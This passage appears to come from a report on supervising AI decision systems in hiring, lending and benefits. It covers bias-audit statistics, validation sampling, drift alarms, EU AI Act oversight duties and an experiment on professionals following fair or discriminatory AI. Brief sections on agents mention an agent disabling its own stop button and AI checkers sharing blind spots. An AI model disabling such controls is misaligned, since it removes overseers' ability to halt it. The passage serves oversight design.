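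In a hybrid decision system the supervisor should also calculate selection rates at every stage. Under the "bottom line" rule in the EEOC guidelines, the agencies usually won't examine the parts of a selection process if the whole process shows no adverse impact. But a model might recommend too few women, and managers might make up the difference by favouring the women it does recommend. The totals would look fine, although the model had rejected good candidates whom no manager ever saw. Some patterns can't be detected from a single employer's data. Among people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4 per cent received no recommendations, more than independent decisions would produce.

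*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) argues that breaking the four-fifths rule is not the same as breaking the law. Under the statute, a claimant has to show that a particular practice causes the gap. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business, and the claimant can still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative with less impact. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), a study of hiring vendors, nonetheless found that the rule significantly affects how their products work.

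The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which the Justice Department announced in June 2026, concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they press employers to make decisions by race to keep their numbers level. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC then scheduled a final rule to withdraw the guidelines, due in November 2026 and effective in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Withdrawal would leave the statute in place, and private claimants and state agencies could still enforce it. A supervisor would still have reason to compute the ratio as a prompt to investigate.

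### Error rates, calibration and paired cases

Groups can have different selection rates because their qualifications differ, so the supervisor next compares errors. For a bank, the wrongful refusal rate is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the system refuses, and the wrongful approval rate is the share of future defaulters whom it approves. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses a standard measure of the first kind of gap, the equal opportunity difference:

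EOD = TPR(disadvantaged group) − TPR(privileged group)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of qualified people who get the favourable decision. If the bank approves 85 per cent of creditworthy applicants in one group and 90 per cent in the other, the difference in TPR is −5 percentage points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of that size, the bank needs nearly 700 creditworthy applicants per group. If only half of applicants are creditworthy, it needs nearly 1,400 applicants per group, and it has to know which of them were creditworthy.

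To check calibration, the supervisor takes everyone to whom the model gave, say, a 70 per cent chance of repaying and counts how many did. If 140 of 200 people in one group repaid, the score was right for that group. If only 110 of 200 in another group did, the score was 15 percentage points too high, and the bank has been lending to people in that group who could not afford it. A score that is too low shuts out good borrowers. The supervisor repeats the count for each band of scores, since a model can be accurate in the middle and wrong near the cut-off, where accuracy matters most.

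Paired cases come closest to testing a single decision for bias. The supervisor copies real applications, changes only a protected trait or a sign of it, such as a first name, and runs both versions. Suppose 500 pairs produce 40 in which the two decisions differ, and in 30 of these the tool rejects only the woman. Random variation should push about equally in both directions, so the supervisor compares 30 with 10:

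z = (30 − 10) / √40 ≈ 3.2

A split of 22 to 18 would give a z of only 0.6. Paired cases need far less data than a comparison of selection rates because the two versions have identical qualifications. The same method can test an entire organisation, including its people. Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed a study in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies.

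However, a model can pass this test and still disadvantage a group. Changing a name leaves the postcode, school and career break unchanged, and any of these may be a proxy for the trait. The pymetrics models scored how people played games, so there was no name to change, yet many positions still failed the selection-rate test.

### When fairness measures conflict

A supervisor who runs all these tests will often find that the system passes some and fails others, and better engineering may not resolve this. Suppose a bank scores two groups of 100 loan applicants, of whom 80 in group A and 60 in group B would repay. The score has two levels. In both groups, 90 per cent of people with a high score and 40 per cent of people with a low score would repay, so the score is equally well calibrated for both. Group A has 80 high scores and group B has 40. The table shows what happens to group B under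 three policies, with group A's results for comparison.

| Policy | Approved | Creditworthy applicants approved | Approved applicants who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: approve high scores | 80 | 72 of 80 (90%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Group B: approve high scores | 40 | 36 of 60 (60%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Group B: match A's selection rate | 80 | 52 of 60 (87%) | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| Group B: match A's approval rate for creditworthy applicants | 85 | 54 of 60 (90%) | 54 of 85 (64%) |

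In the last two rows, the bank picks the extra borrowers at random from those with low scores. If the bank applies one cut-off to everyone, it refuses 40 per cent of creditworthy applicants in group B and 10 per cent in group A. Making those two rates equal raises the number of bad loans in group B from 4 to 31, which hurts the borrowers as well as the bank.

The reason is a line of arithmetic. Let r be the share of a group who would repay, t the share of those people whom the bank approves, s the group's selection rate, and v the share of approved applicants who repay. Then:

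r × t = s × v

Both sides equal the share of the group who get a loan and repay it. If r differs between two groups, then t, s and v cannot all be the same for both, unless the bank makes no good loans. A better model could equalise t and v at 90 per cent, but the selection rates would then be 80 per cent in group A and 60 per cent in group B, and the wrongful approval rates would be 40 and 15 per cent. With t and v equal, the wrongful approval rates could match only if the model never approved a bad loan.

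Somebody therefore has to choose which measure of fairness to use. An organisation that cares most about sharing an opportunity might compare selection rates, while one that worries about turning away qualified people might compare wrongful refusals. A lender might insist on calibration so that a score means the same for everyone. EU law does not settle the choice. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, point out that the AI Act mentions fairness five times but never defines it in its binding text. They also distinguish group fairness, under which groups receive proportionally similar outcomes, from individual fairness, under which people with the same attributes receive similar predictions. The bank's single cut-off treats people with the same score alike but gives the groups very different outcomes.

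The choice can make a model less accurate, and an organisation can sometimes measure by how much. Gaudeul and colleagues could not correct their models satisfactorily for gender and nationality at once, so they removed both traits from the inputs. The accuracy of their banking model fell from 91.7 to 84.5 per cent. Those figures come from only 528 people and no separate test set, so they may not hold elsewhere, but a manager should see similar figures before deciding whether to approve such a change. The person who makes the choice should record it, with the reasons and the largest acceptable gap, before seeing the results. Otherwise, an organisation with enough measures and groups to pick from can almost always find a comparison that it passes.

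### Validating decisions against an independent answer

A system can pass its bias tests and still make equally bad decisions for every group, so the supervisor also needs to validate its decisions. This requires a reference answer that does not come from the system, which might be a biopsy in medicine, the repayment record in lending, or a fresh decision by an experienced caseworker in a benefits office.

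When the reference is a human judgement, the reviewer should decide before seeing the AI's output, or the test will partly measure how persuasive that output is. The cases should be a random sample of all the system's decisions. Complaints and overrides help find problems, but they can't show how common those problems are, because people rarely complain about errors in their favour.

A random sample can still include a larger share of rare cases than of common ones. Suppose a system approves 9,000 claims and refuses 1,000, and a supervisor randomly samples 300 of each. Reviewers find 6 wrong approvals (2 per cent) and 45 wrong refusals (15 per cent). Combining the two samples gives 51 errors in 600, or 8.5 per cent, which is far too high an estimate for the whole system because refusals make up half the sample but only a tenth of the decisions. Weighting the two error rates by the shares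 of approvals and refusals among all decisions gives an estimate of 3.3 per cent.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If an AI is wrong on 2 per cent of yes-or-no cases and the reviewers are wrong on 5 per cent, and their errors are independent, the two will disagree on nearly 7 per cent of cases. Most of those disagreements will come from the reviewers' errors. A third person should settle these cases without knowing which answer came from the AI.

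A supervisor who checks 300 cases and finds no serious errors can say, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the true rate of serious errors is below about 1 per cent. If the rate were 1 per cent, the chance of finding none in 300 cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. In a system that handles a million cases a year, a rate just below 1 per cent would mean nearly 10,000 serious errors. When a sample contains no serious errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the approximate upper limit on the rate, so showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases. The calculation applies to each group separately. If 30 of the 300 cases came from a minority group, the rate for that group could be almost 10 per cent.

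Evidence that supports one use of a system may not support another. Under the EEOC guidelines, employers can justify a hiring test with several kinds of evidence, including a correlation between scores and later job performance, but evidence that is good enough for setting a pass mark may not be good enough for ranking candidates. For example, a test may separate clearly unsuitable candidates from plausible ones but not reliably distinguish between candidates with similar scores.

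### Missing outcomes and proxy labels

Often the reference answer exists only for the people whom the system favoured. If a bank approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 630 repay, it knows that 90 per cent of its approvals were right, but not how many of its 300 refusals were. Its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 63 per cent, if all 300 would have repaid, to 93 per cent, if all would have defaulted. More data of the same kind will not narrow that range, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay.

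The bank could look for the missing outcomes elsewhere, such as in the records of other lenders who approved the same people. It could also approve a random sample of the applicants it would have refused. If it approved 100 of the 300 and 40 repaid, it would estimate that roughly 30 to 50 per cent of its refusals were mistaken. Random approval costs money and burdens the people who default, so a bank might restrict it to small loans and applicants just below the cut-off. A hospital cannot randomly ignore suspected bleeds, but it can do follow-up scans on a sample of patients whom the software cleared.

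Overrides hide outcomes in the same way. When an officer refuses a loan that the model would have granted, nobody learns whether the model was right. The organisation should at least record the model's recommendation and the officer's reason, so that an analyst can count these cases separately.

A recorded outcome can also measure the wrong thing. An outcome that stands in for the one of interest is called a proxy label. Arrests are a poor proxy for crimes because they depend on where the police patrol, and past spending on a patient is a poor proxy for illness because some sick people get little care. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The label was therefore closer to a measure of resemblance to current employees than of how well someone would do the job, and Bommasani and colleagues did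 not test whether the games predict performance. If a company's past hiring was biased, such a model could match its label perfectly and still repeat the bias. Tests of error rates and calibration would not reveal this because they use the same label. To find the problem, the supervisor has to ask how each outcome came to be recorded.

### Drift and updates

Validation describes the system and the cases as they were when the supervisor drew the sample. Loan defaults take months to appear, so a bank also needs earlier warnings. It can track the mix of applicants, the distribution of scores, the refusal rate and the override rate. Suppose the model handles 500 applications a week and normally refuses 20 per cent of them. Chance will typically move the weekly refusal rate by about 1.8 percentage points either way. An alarm set at three times that distance, below 14.6 or above 25.4 per cent,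 will rarely be triggered by chance.

A more sensitive alarm catches smaller changes sooner but wastes more time on false alarms. If a supervisor checks 20 measures each week and sets each alarm at the usual 5 per cent level, an average of one alarm a week will sound when nothing is wrong. The supervisor should also track groups separately, because refusals can rise for one group and fall for another while the total stays the same. An alarm can show that something has changed, but not why. A supplier may have changed the format of its income data, or a plant closure may have made applicants poorer, in which case the model may be right to refuse more of them.

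An updated model should be validated before anyone relies on it. The supervisor can run the old and new versions on 1,000 cases with settled answers. If 35 outputs change from wrong to right and 25 change from right to wrong, accuracy rises by one percentage point despite 25 new errors. Reviewers should read all 25 in case they fall mainly on one group or involve serious harm. They should also add new cases for each update, because an old test set gradually stops resembling current work and a provider may tune the model to it. Once reviewers confirm a fault, someone still has to change the model or the workflow.

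### Open-ended outputs and agents

A letter to a claimant or a summary of a medical record has no single right answer to compare it with, so reviewers usually mark it against a rubric. This is a list of criteria, such as whether the letter states the correct deadline and gives the reason for the refusal. Rubrics make judgements more consistent, though marking by hand is slow. However, high agreement between reviewers can mostly reflect the fact that nearly everything passes. If two reviewers each passed 90 per cent of letters, chosen at random, they would still agree on 82 per cent, so 90 per cent agreement is only eight percentage points above chance. A letter that meets nine criteria out of ten may still have the wrong deadline, so a supervisor should make such criteria compulsory instead of relying on total points.

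AI agents take actions as well as write text. An agent that takes 40 steps per task and makes a harmful mistake in 1 per cent of steps will make at least one in about a third of its tasks, so the supervisor has to check the steps as well as the finished result. One way to do this is replay, in which the supervisor runs a past task again in a copy of the original environment and changes one thing, such as the model version or the customer's name. Bommasani and colleagues used the same idea on simpler models when they had pymetrics rescore 1,000 sampled applicants with 495 of its models. This worked because those models always give the same score for the same input, although pymetrics could rescore only 939 of the applicants after changes to its infrastructure. Agents often behave differently from run to run. If a fault occurs in 20 per cent of runs, three replays will miss it about half the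 time, and the copied environment may lack the conditions that caused it.

Spot checks examine what the agent actually did, but they can easily miss rare harms. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who examines 500 at random has only a 39 per cent chance of seeing even one harmful action. It makes more sense to check every payment, deletion and change of access rights, and to sample the rest. The sample is still necessary because the list of dangerous actions includes only those that somebody thought of beforehand.

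A second AI can read far more than any person, but it needs supervision too. As with a human supervisor, most of its warnings will be false when errors are rare. If 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, a checker that catches 90 per cent of them and flags 5 per cent of correct outputs raises about 50 false alarms for every 9 real errors. A checker may also miss the same errors as the system it checks, particularly if both come from the same model. A supervisor can test for this by having people judge a random sample of the outputs that the checker cleared, without seeing its verdict. If 300 of these contain no serious error, the supervisor again knows only that the rate among cleared outputs is below about 1 per cent.

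### What the supervisor has to know

A supervisor does not need to derive these formulas, because an organisation can divide oversight among several people, as in the framework of Gaube and colleagues. An analyst can choose sample sizes, correct for multiple tests, weight the samples and set the alarms. The supervisor must be able to ask what the denominator of each rate is, which people are missing from the data and how large a problem the test could have failed to detect.

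Other parts depend on knowing the work. An analyst may not realise that caseworkers record a claim as "withdrawn" when the claimant gave up, or that one branch enters income before tax and another after it. Someone who has handled claims is more likely to know. Such a mistake can spoil a whole validation, even if the mathematics is good.

An analyst also cannot decide alone which fairness measure to use, how serious each kind of error is or how large a gap the organisation will accept. With 1,000 applicants per group, the analyst can report that the observed ratio is 0.80 and that the true ratio plausibly lies between 0.69 and 0.93. The supervisor then decides whether to keep using the tool in the meantime, or refers that decision to someone they can reach who has the authority to stop it.

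## What laws and regulators require of the supervisor

EU law will soon require that the supervisors of many AI systems have the authority to stop them. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used for hiring, credit scoring, education and public benefits. Some of these duties fall on the provider (the organisation that develops the system) and others on the deployer (the organisation that uses it). The articles on supervision set out what the provider and the deployer owe the supervisor, but place no duties on the supervisor personally. These articles show only what the law demands and are not evidence of how well anyone supervises.

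### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The provider must supply the system in a form that lets the supervisor do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

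The supervisor must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. For a lending model, that would include knowing how often it errs and for which applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the provider's technical documentation has to cover accuracy for specific groups. Those figures come from the provider's tests, so a bank whose applicants differ from those in the tests still has to validate the model on its own cases.

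The supervisor must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is the weakest of the five, because a loan officer can know about automation bias and still copy the score at the end of a long shift. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, no earlier EU law names a cognitive bias, and they found nothing in the drafting history explaining why the Act names only this one. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. Yet a supervisor who overrides too readily can add more errors than they remove.

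The supervisor must also be able to interpret the output correctly. If a model gives an applicant a score of 70, the loan officer has to know whether that means the applicant has a 70 per cent chance of repaying or ranks above 70 per cent of other applicants.

In any particular situation, the supervisor must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. In practice, a recruiter can disregard a ranking by reading the applications in another order, but reversing a rejection may require contacting an applicant who has already received the letter.

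Finally, the supervisor must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that halts it in a safe state. A non-binding guide by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives the example of a smart insulin pump that proposes the wrong dose because of a faulty blood reading. Somebody must be able to stop the pump, but switching it off could leave the patient without insulin. A benefits office that halts its software likewise needs staff who can process claims by hand.

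These abilities cover most of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. Awareness of automation bias relates somewhat to self-control, but none of the five abilities concerns the supervisor's intentions. Article 14 also sets no minimum hit rate or maximum false-alarm rate. The list ends with overriding and stopping, and does not include changing the workflow so that an error stops recurring.

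Recital 73 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory passage reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that a system should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that it cannot override itself. This matters for AI agents because a stop button is of little use if the agent can disable it.

### Two people for biometric identification

Stricter rules apply to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

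The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer who copies the first catches no extra mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1 per cent. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the figure stays at 10 per cent. Requiring two confirmations also causes reviewers to miss more true matches. If each reviewer independently rejects 10 per cent of true matches, 19 per cent will not get both confirmations.

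The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where requiring two reviewers is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those areas can deprive someone of their liberty. Another provision offers partial protection. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, police who search recorded material with such a system may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on its output.

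### What the deployer owes the supervisor

Under Article 26(2), deployers must assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A supervisor can meet one of these requirements and not another. For example, a trained supervisor lacks authority if a manager cancels every override, and even one with full authority lacks support if given only 15 seconds per case. The article doesn't specify how much of each is necessary. It sets no examination, minimum hours of training or maximum caseload, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

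Other parts of Article 26 come closer to system-level oversight. Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, as the Act defines that term, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules of financial services law.

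Deployers must also keep the system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. An employer that deletes them after six months will probably do so before it knows how well the people it hired perform. Anyone who wants to check hiring decisions against later performance should therefore ask, before the system goes live, for the logs to be kept longer.

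### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them (law firm Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*).

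Many older systems may remain exempt for longer. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the high-risk duties generally apply to a system already on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that installs a hiring tool in 2026 and does not significantly change its design might therefore use it well into the 2030s without having any duties to its supervisor under Articles 14 and 26.

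The Omnibus also weakened the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which already applied. The article used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the old and new wording. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

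Under the new wording, a regulator can ask mainly what the employer did to teach staff, whereas before it could ask whether they knew enough. The measures must still take account of people's experience, the setting and those whom the system affects. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, confirms that Article 4 requires neither certificates nor standardised courses, but recommends that employers keep records of their training. A lack of AI literacy that leads to harm may count as a breach of the duty of care.

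Authorities have been able to enforce Article 4 since 2 August 2026. Until December 2027, it is the Act's main enforceable requirement on a supervisor's skill, though it is general and also covers occasional chatbot users.

Supervisors who test for bias often lack sensitive data such as ethnicity. The Omnibus makes their job easier through the new Article 4a, which allows deployers, as well as providers, to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. No other party may have access, and the organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Article 4a permits deployers to process this data but does not require them to, so an organisation can still decline to look for bias.

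### Guidance and draft standards

The Commission has said more about which systems are high-risk than about how to supervise them. As of June 2026, it had not yet issued its guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

Technical standards will probably contain most of the detail. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, is the English version of a draft European standard on human oversight. It divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. It has clauses on reaction times, overload, training material and cases where nobody could intervene in real time. It treats testing for automation bias separately from awareness of it, and includes mechanisms to keep biometric reviewers independent of one another. According to DIN, the public could comment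 until 7 October 2026, so the text may change.

BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3* states that the draft is primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. An employer that buys a finished product may find less in it about running an oversight team. Two other drafts may help. One is international guidance on human oversight, which was open for comment until February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025). The other is a European standard on assessing and mitigating bias, which was still in development when CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* described it.

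AESIA's guide offers a method for raising awareness called "forced error". The name suggests deliberate mistakes, like the simulated anomalies in the EDPS checklist.

### When does a person's involvement count?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises with safeguards, or to which the person has consented. The restriction does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities therefore require this involvement to be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

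The SCHUFA ruling made this harder to satisfy, because the court considered whether the bank's final decision depended decisively on the score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. Training an employee and letting them override the score does not solve the problem if the score still determines the outcome in nearly every case.

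The test in the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is whether there is "meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision. The Act permits more automated decisions than before, provided that people can object and obtain human intervention, but keeps tighter limits on decisions involving sensitive data. Under older guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, reviewers should learn the system's limitations, get a sense of how often it could be wrong, and be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding it.

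California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making set three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. If a business meets all three conditions, the rules don't cover the technology, and people lose the rights they would otherwise have had, such as opting out. Businesses already using such technology must comply with the regulations from January 2027.

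An organisation therefore benefits under the GDPR and the Californian rules from putting a person in the process, which gives it a motive to exaggerate what that person does. The AI Act does not offer the same benefit. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026). However, a loophole lets a provider decide for itself that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer to such a system anyway, in which case Article 14 would not protect those affected.

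Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments and sorts systems into four levels of impact. A person must make the final decision at the two highest levels, and training requirements become stricter as the impact rises.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, applies to companies that manage work through an app, such as food delivery services. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must also evaluate the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved, and change or discontinue a system if necessary to stop discrimination. Of the laws discussed here, this comes closest to requiring oversight and redesign of the whole system.

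| Law or guidance | Skill | Authority | Training | Protection for those who override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | "Necessary competence" | To disregard, override, reverse or stop | "Necessary" training, with no set content | None specified, apart from "necessary support" |
| GDPR, Article 22, and EU guidelines | Competence to change the decision | To change the decision | None specified | None specified |
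| Platform Work Directive | Necessary competence | To override automated decisions | Necessary training | Protection from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment |
| UK law and regulator's guidance | Understanding of the system's limits | To go against its recommendation | Initial and refresher training, in guidance | Guidance says reviewers should not fear a penalty |
| California's privacy regulations | Ability to interpret and use the output | To make or change the decision | No separate requirement for reviewers | None specified |
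| Canada's directive | Ability to review, explain and oversee the system | To make the final decision at the two highest levels | Increases with impact | None specified |

Nearly every rule in the table requires the supervisor to have authority, but only the Platform Work Directive makes it unlawful to punish the supervisor for using it. A delivery company's supervisor who reinstates a suspended courier has this protection, while a bank's supervisor who overturns a mortgage refusal has to rely on ordinary employment law. It is hard to see why the bank's supervisor should not have the same protection.

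### Twelve false assumptions

The 2025 EDPS briefing explains why rules like these may achieve less than expected. It lists 12 assumptions about human oversight that are often wrong and illustrates most of them with a real case.

| Assumption | Why it can fail |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions it was designed for | In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal |
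| The system will pass unusual cases to a person | It may carry on despite high uncertainty unless its designers built in a handover |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Suggestions shape which options a person considers |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | A person who accepts outputs because a machine produced them adds nothing |
| Operators have authority to decide | They may fear the consequences if the system later proves right |
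| People and machines work better together | Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX struggled to override an automatic system about which they had too little information and training |
| Operators have suitable means of overriding | Advisers in Polish job centres could formally override a profiling tool, but some managers discouraged or prohibited it |
| Transparency and explanations improve oversight | Explanations of routine cases may not reveal where a model fails |
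| Oversight can make up for a system's defects | IBM's Watson for Oncology relied on doctors to catch unsafe advice, and many lacked the time or understanding |
| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police reportedly often lacked the training to interpret a risk score for partner violence |
| Operators are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching television on a phone when the car killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
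| Operators have fitting intentions | Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme worked to targets that rewarded the number of debt notices |

The EDPS chose these cases because they had gone wrong, so they show that each assumption can fail, but not how often. Some assumptions are also truer than the list suggests. For example, the EDPS accepts that explanations can help people understand a system in general, and mainly doubts that they help in the unusual cases where a supervisor is most needed.

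The list is most useful when read alongside the legal texts. Polish advisers had the override power that Article 14 requires, but their managers took it away in practice. A regulator who inspected only the software would have found a working override. The EDPS therefore asks employers to provide secure jobs, enough time for each review and protection from reprisals. It also cites the Joint Research Centre experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, in which professionals tended to put the company's interests before fairness.

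### Who answers for automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticise Article 14 for placing the duty about automation bias on the provider, when it should fall on the deployer instead, or at least on both. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls the workload, the training, the choice of staff and what happens to someone who objects, all of which can affect how readily people defer to a machine. For example, a provider can warn users about automation bias but cannot prevent a hospital from giving one doctor 300 scans a night.

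Laux and Ruschemeier argue that "necessary competence, training and authority" in Article 26(2) of the AI Act should be read together with Article 14, which would also require deployers to address automation bias as far as they control its causes. They call this reading plausible, but a court might disagree because Article 26 never mentions automation bias.

Enforcement would still be difficult because awareness is a state of mind. A single mistaken approval does not prove automation bias, since a careful person can also be wrong, and repeating the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions and the records, including the time stamps on decisions. If a reviewer approved 200 refusals at four seconds each, an expert could say with some confidence that the reviewer had not read the files, but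 slower reviews would be much weaker evidence.

Proving bias also requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Langer, Baum and Schlicker give an example in which a provider defines fairness by the four-fifths ratio. Ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the employer invites four men and three women. The ratio of the women's invitation rate to the men's is 0.75, which falls below the 0.8 threshold and counts as unfair by the provider's definition. The employer may still reasonably judge the process fair, since inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such ratios, and the supervisor has to follow the law whatever threshold the provider chose.

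The duty could even encourage the opposite mistake, overriding the system when it is right. A provider anxious to comply might fill the screen with doubts about its own system, because needless overrides would harm the deployer and the people affected rather than the provider. In signal detection terms, these warnings would lower the supervisor's threshold for overriding without improving sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones.

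Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, cover all the relevant biases, and bind deployers as well as providers. The draft European standard's clause on testing for automation bias is a step in that direction. Langer and colleagues, in their paper on testing compliance, add that a checklist based on Article 14 could never be complete, because the article's requirements can always be made more specific. Because of the cost, Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that lawmakers will insist on experiments for every high-risk system. Lawmakers could reasonably start by requiring them for systems that can take away someone's income or liberty.

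### Green's case for institutional oversight

A more radical objection is that rules on human oversight make matters worse by allowing bad systems into use. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, so the rules give false reassurance. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm on the grounds that an official will check it, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

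Green would make institutions responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

The usual argument for having a supervisor is that somebody must answer for the decisions. AESIA's guide places final responsibility on people at the provider and the organisation using the system, and says they must therefore be able to monitor it. But without real power, they would only take the blame for decisions they cannot change. A supervisor is also needed in practice, because a public review in January cannot detect a fault that begins in June, such as a system refusing valid claims after a data supplier changes its format. Someone with training and authority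 has to notice the change, suspend the system and reopen the claims.

Green's proposal leaves room for supervisors where evidence shows that they help, so the disagreement is mainly about who has to prove what, and when. Article 14 requires effective oversight in principle, but neither it nor Article 26 requires a deployer to measure, before the system starts making decisions, how many errors its supervisors catch. For public benefits or policing, where the people affected can't choose another provider, it is better to follow Green's order, which is to test the supervisors on known errors first and put the system into use only if they catch enough of them.

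## Controlled experiments: do people correct wrong and biased AI advice?

Green wants agencies to test supervisors on known errors, and an experiment can do that because the researcher knows which advice is wrong. It can also separate two failures that are often hard to see in an employer's records. A loan officer who accepts a wrong score seems to agree with the model, and one who rejects a correct score seems to be using their judgement. Making staff more suspicious of the AI should lead them to accept fewer wrong scores but reject more correct ones.

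### A fair AI and a discriminatory one

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, run by the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre. The Centre first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for doing a job. They also received a loan of 100 points, which tripled in value, and chose how much to repay. On average they got 61 sums right and paid back 108 points.

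Each professional then chose between the applicants in 12 pairs, knowing only their gender, age, nationality, education, income and "interview" score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired did more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower paid back more. Of the professionals, 460 decided without AI, 474 had an AI built to be fair, which ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had a discriminatory AI, which strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

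The warning seems to have made no difference. Participants followed both AIs equally often and rated them equally fair. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. When a woman and a man were otherwise alike, the woman had a 54.2% chance of getting the job or loan. An Italian competing with a German had a 47.2% chance, but the difference from 50% was not statistically significant. The professionals did show a statistically significant preference for applicants from their own country.

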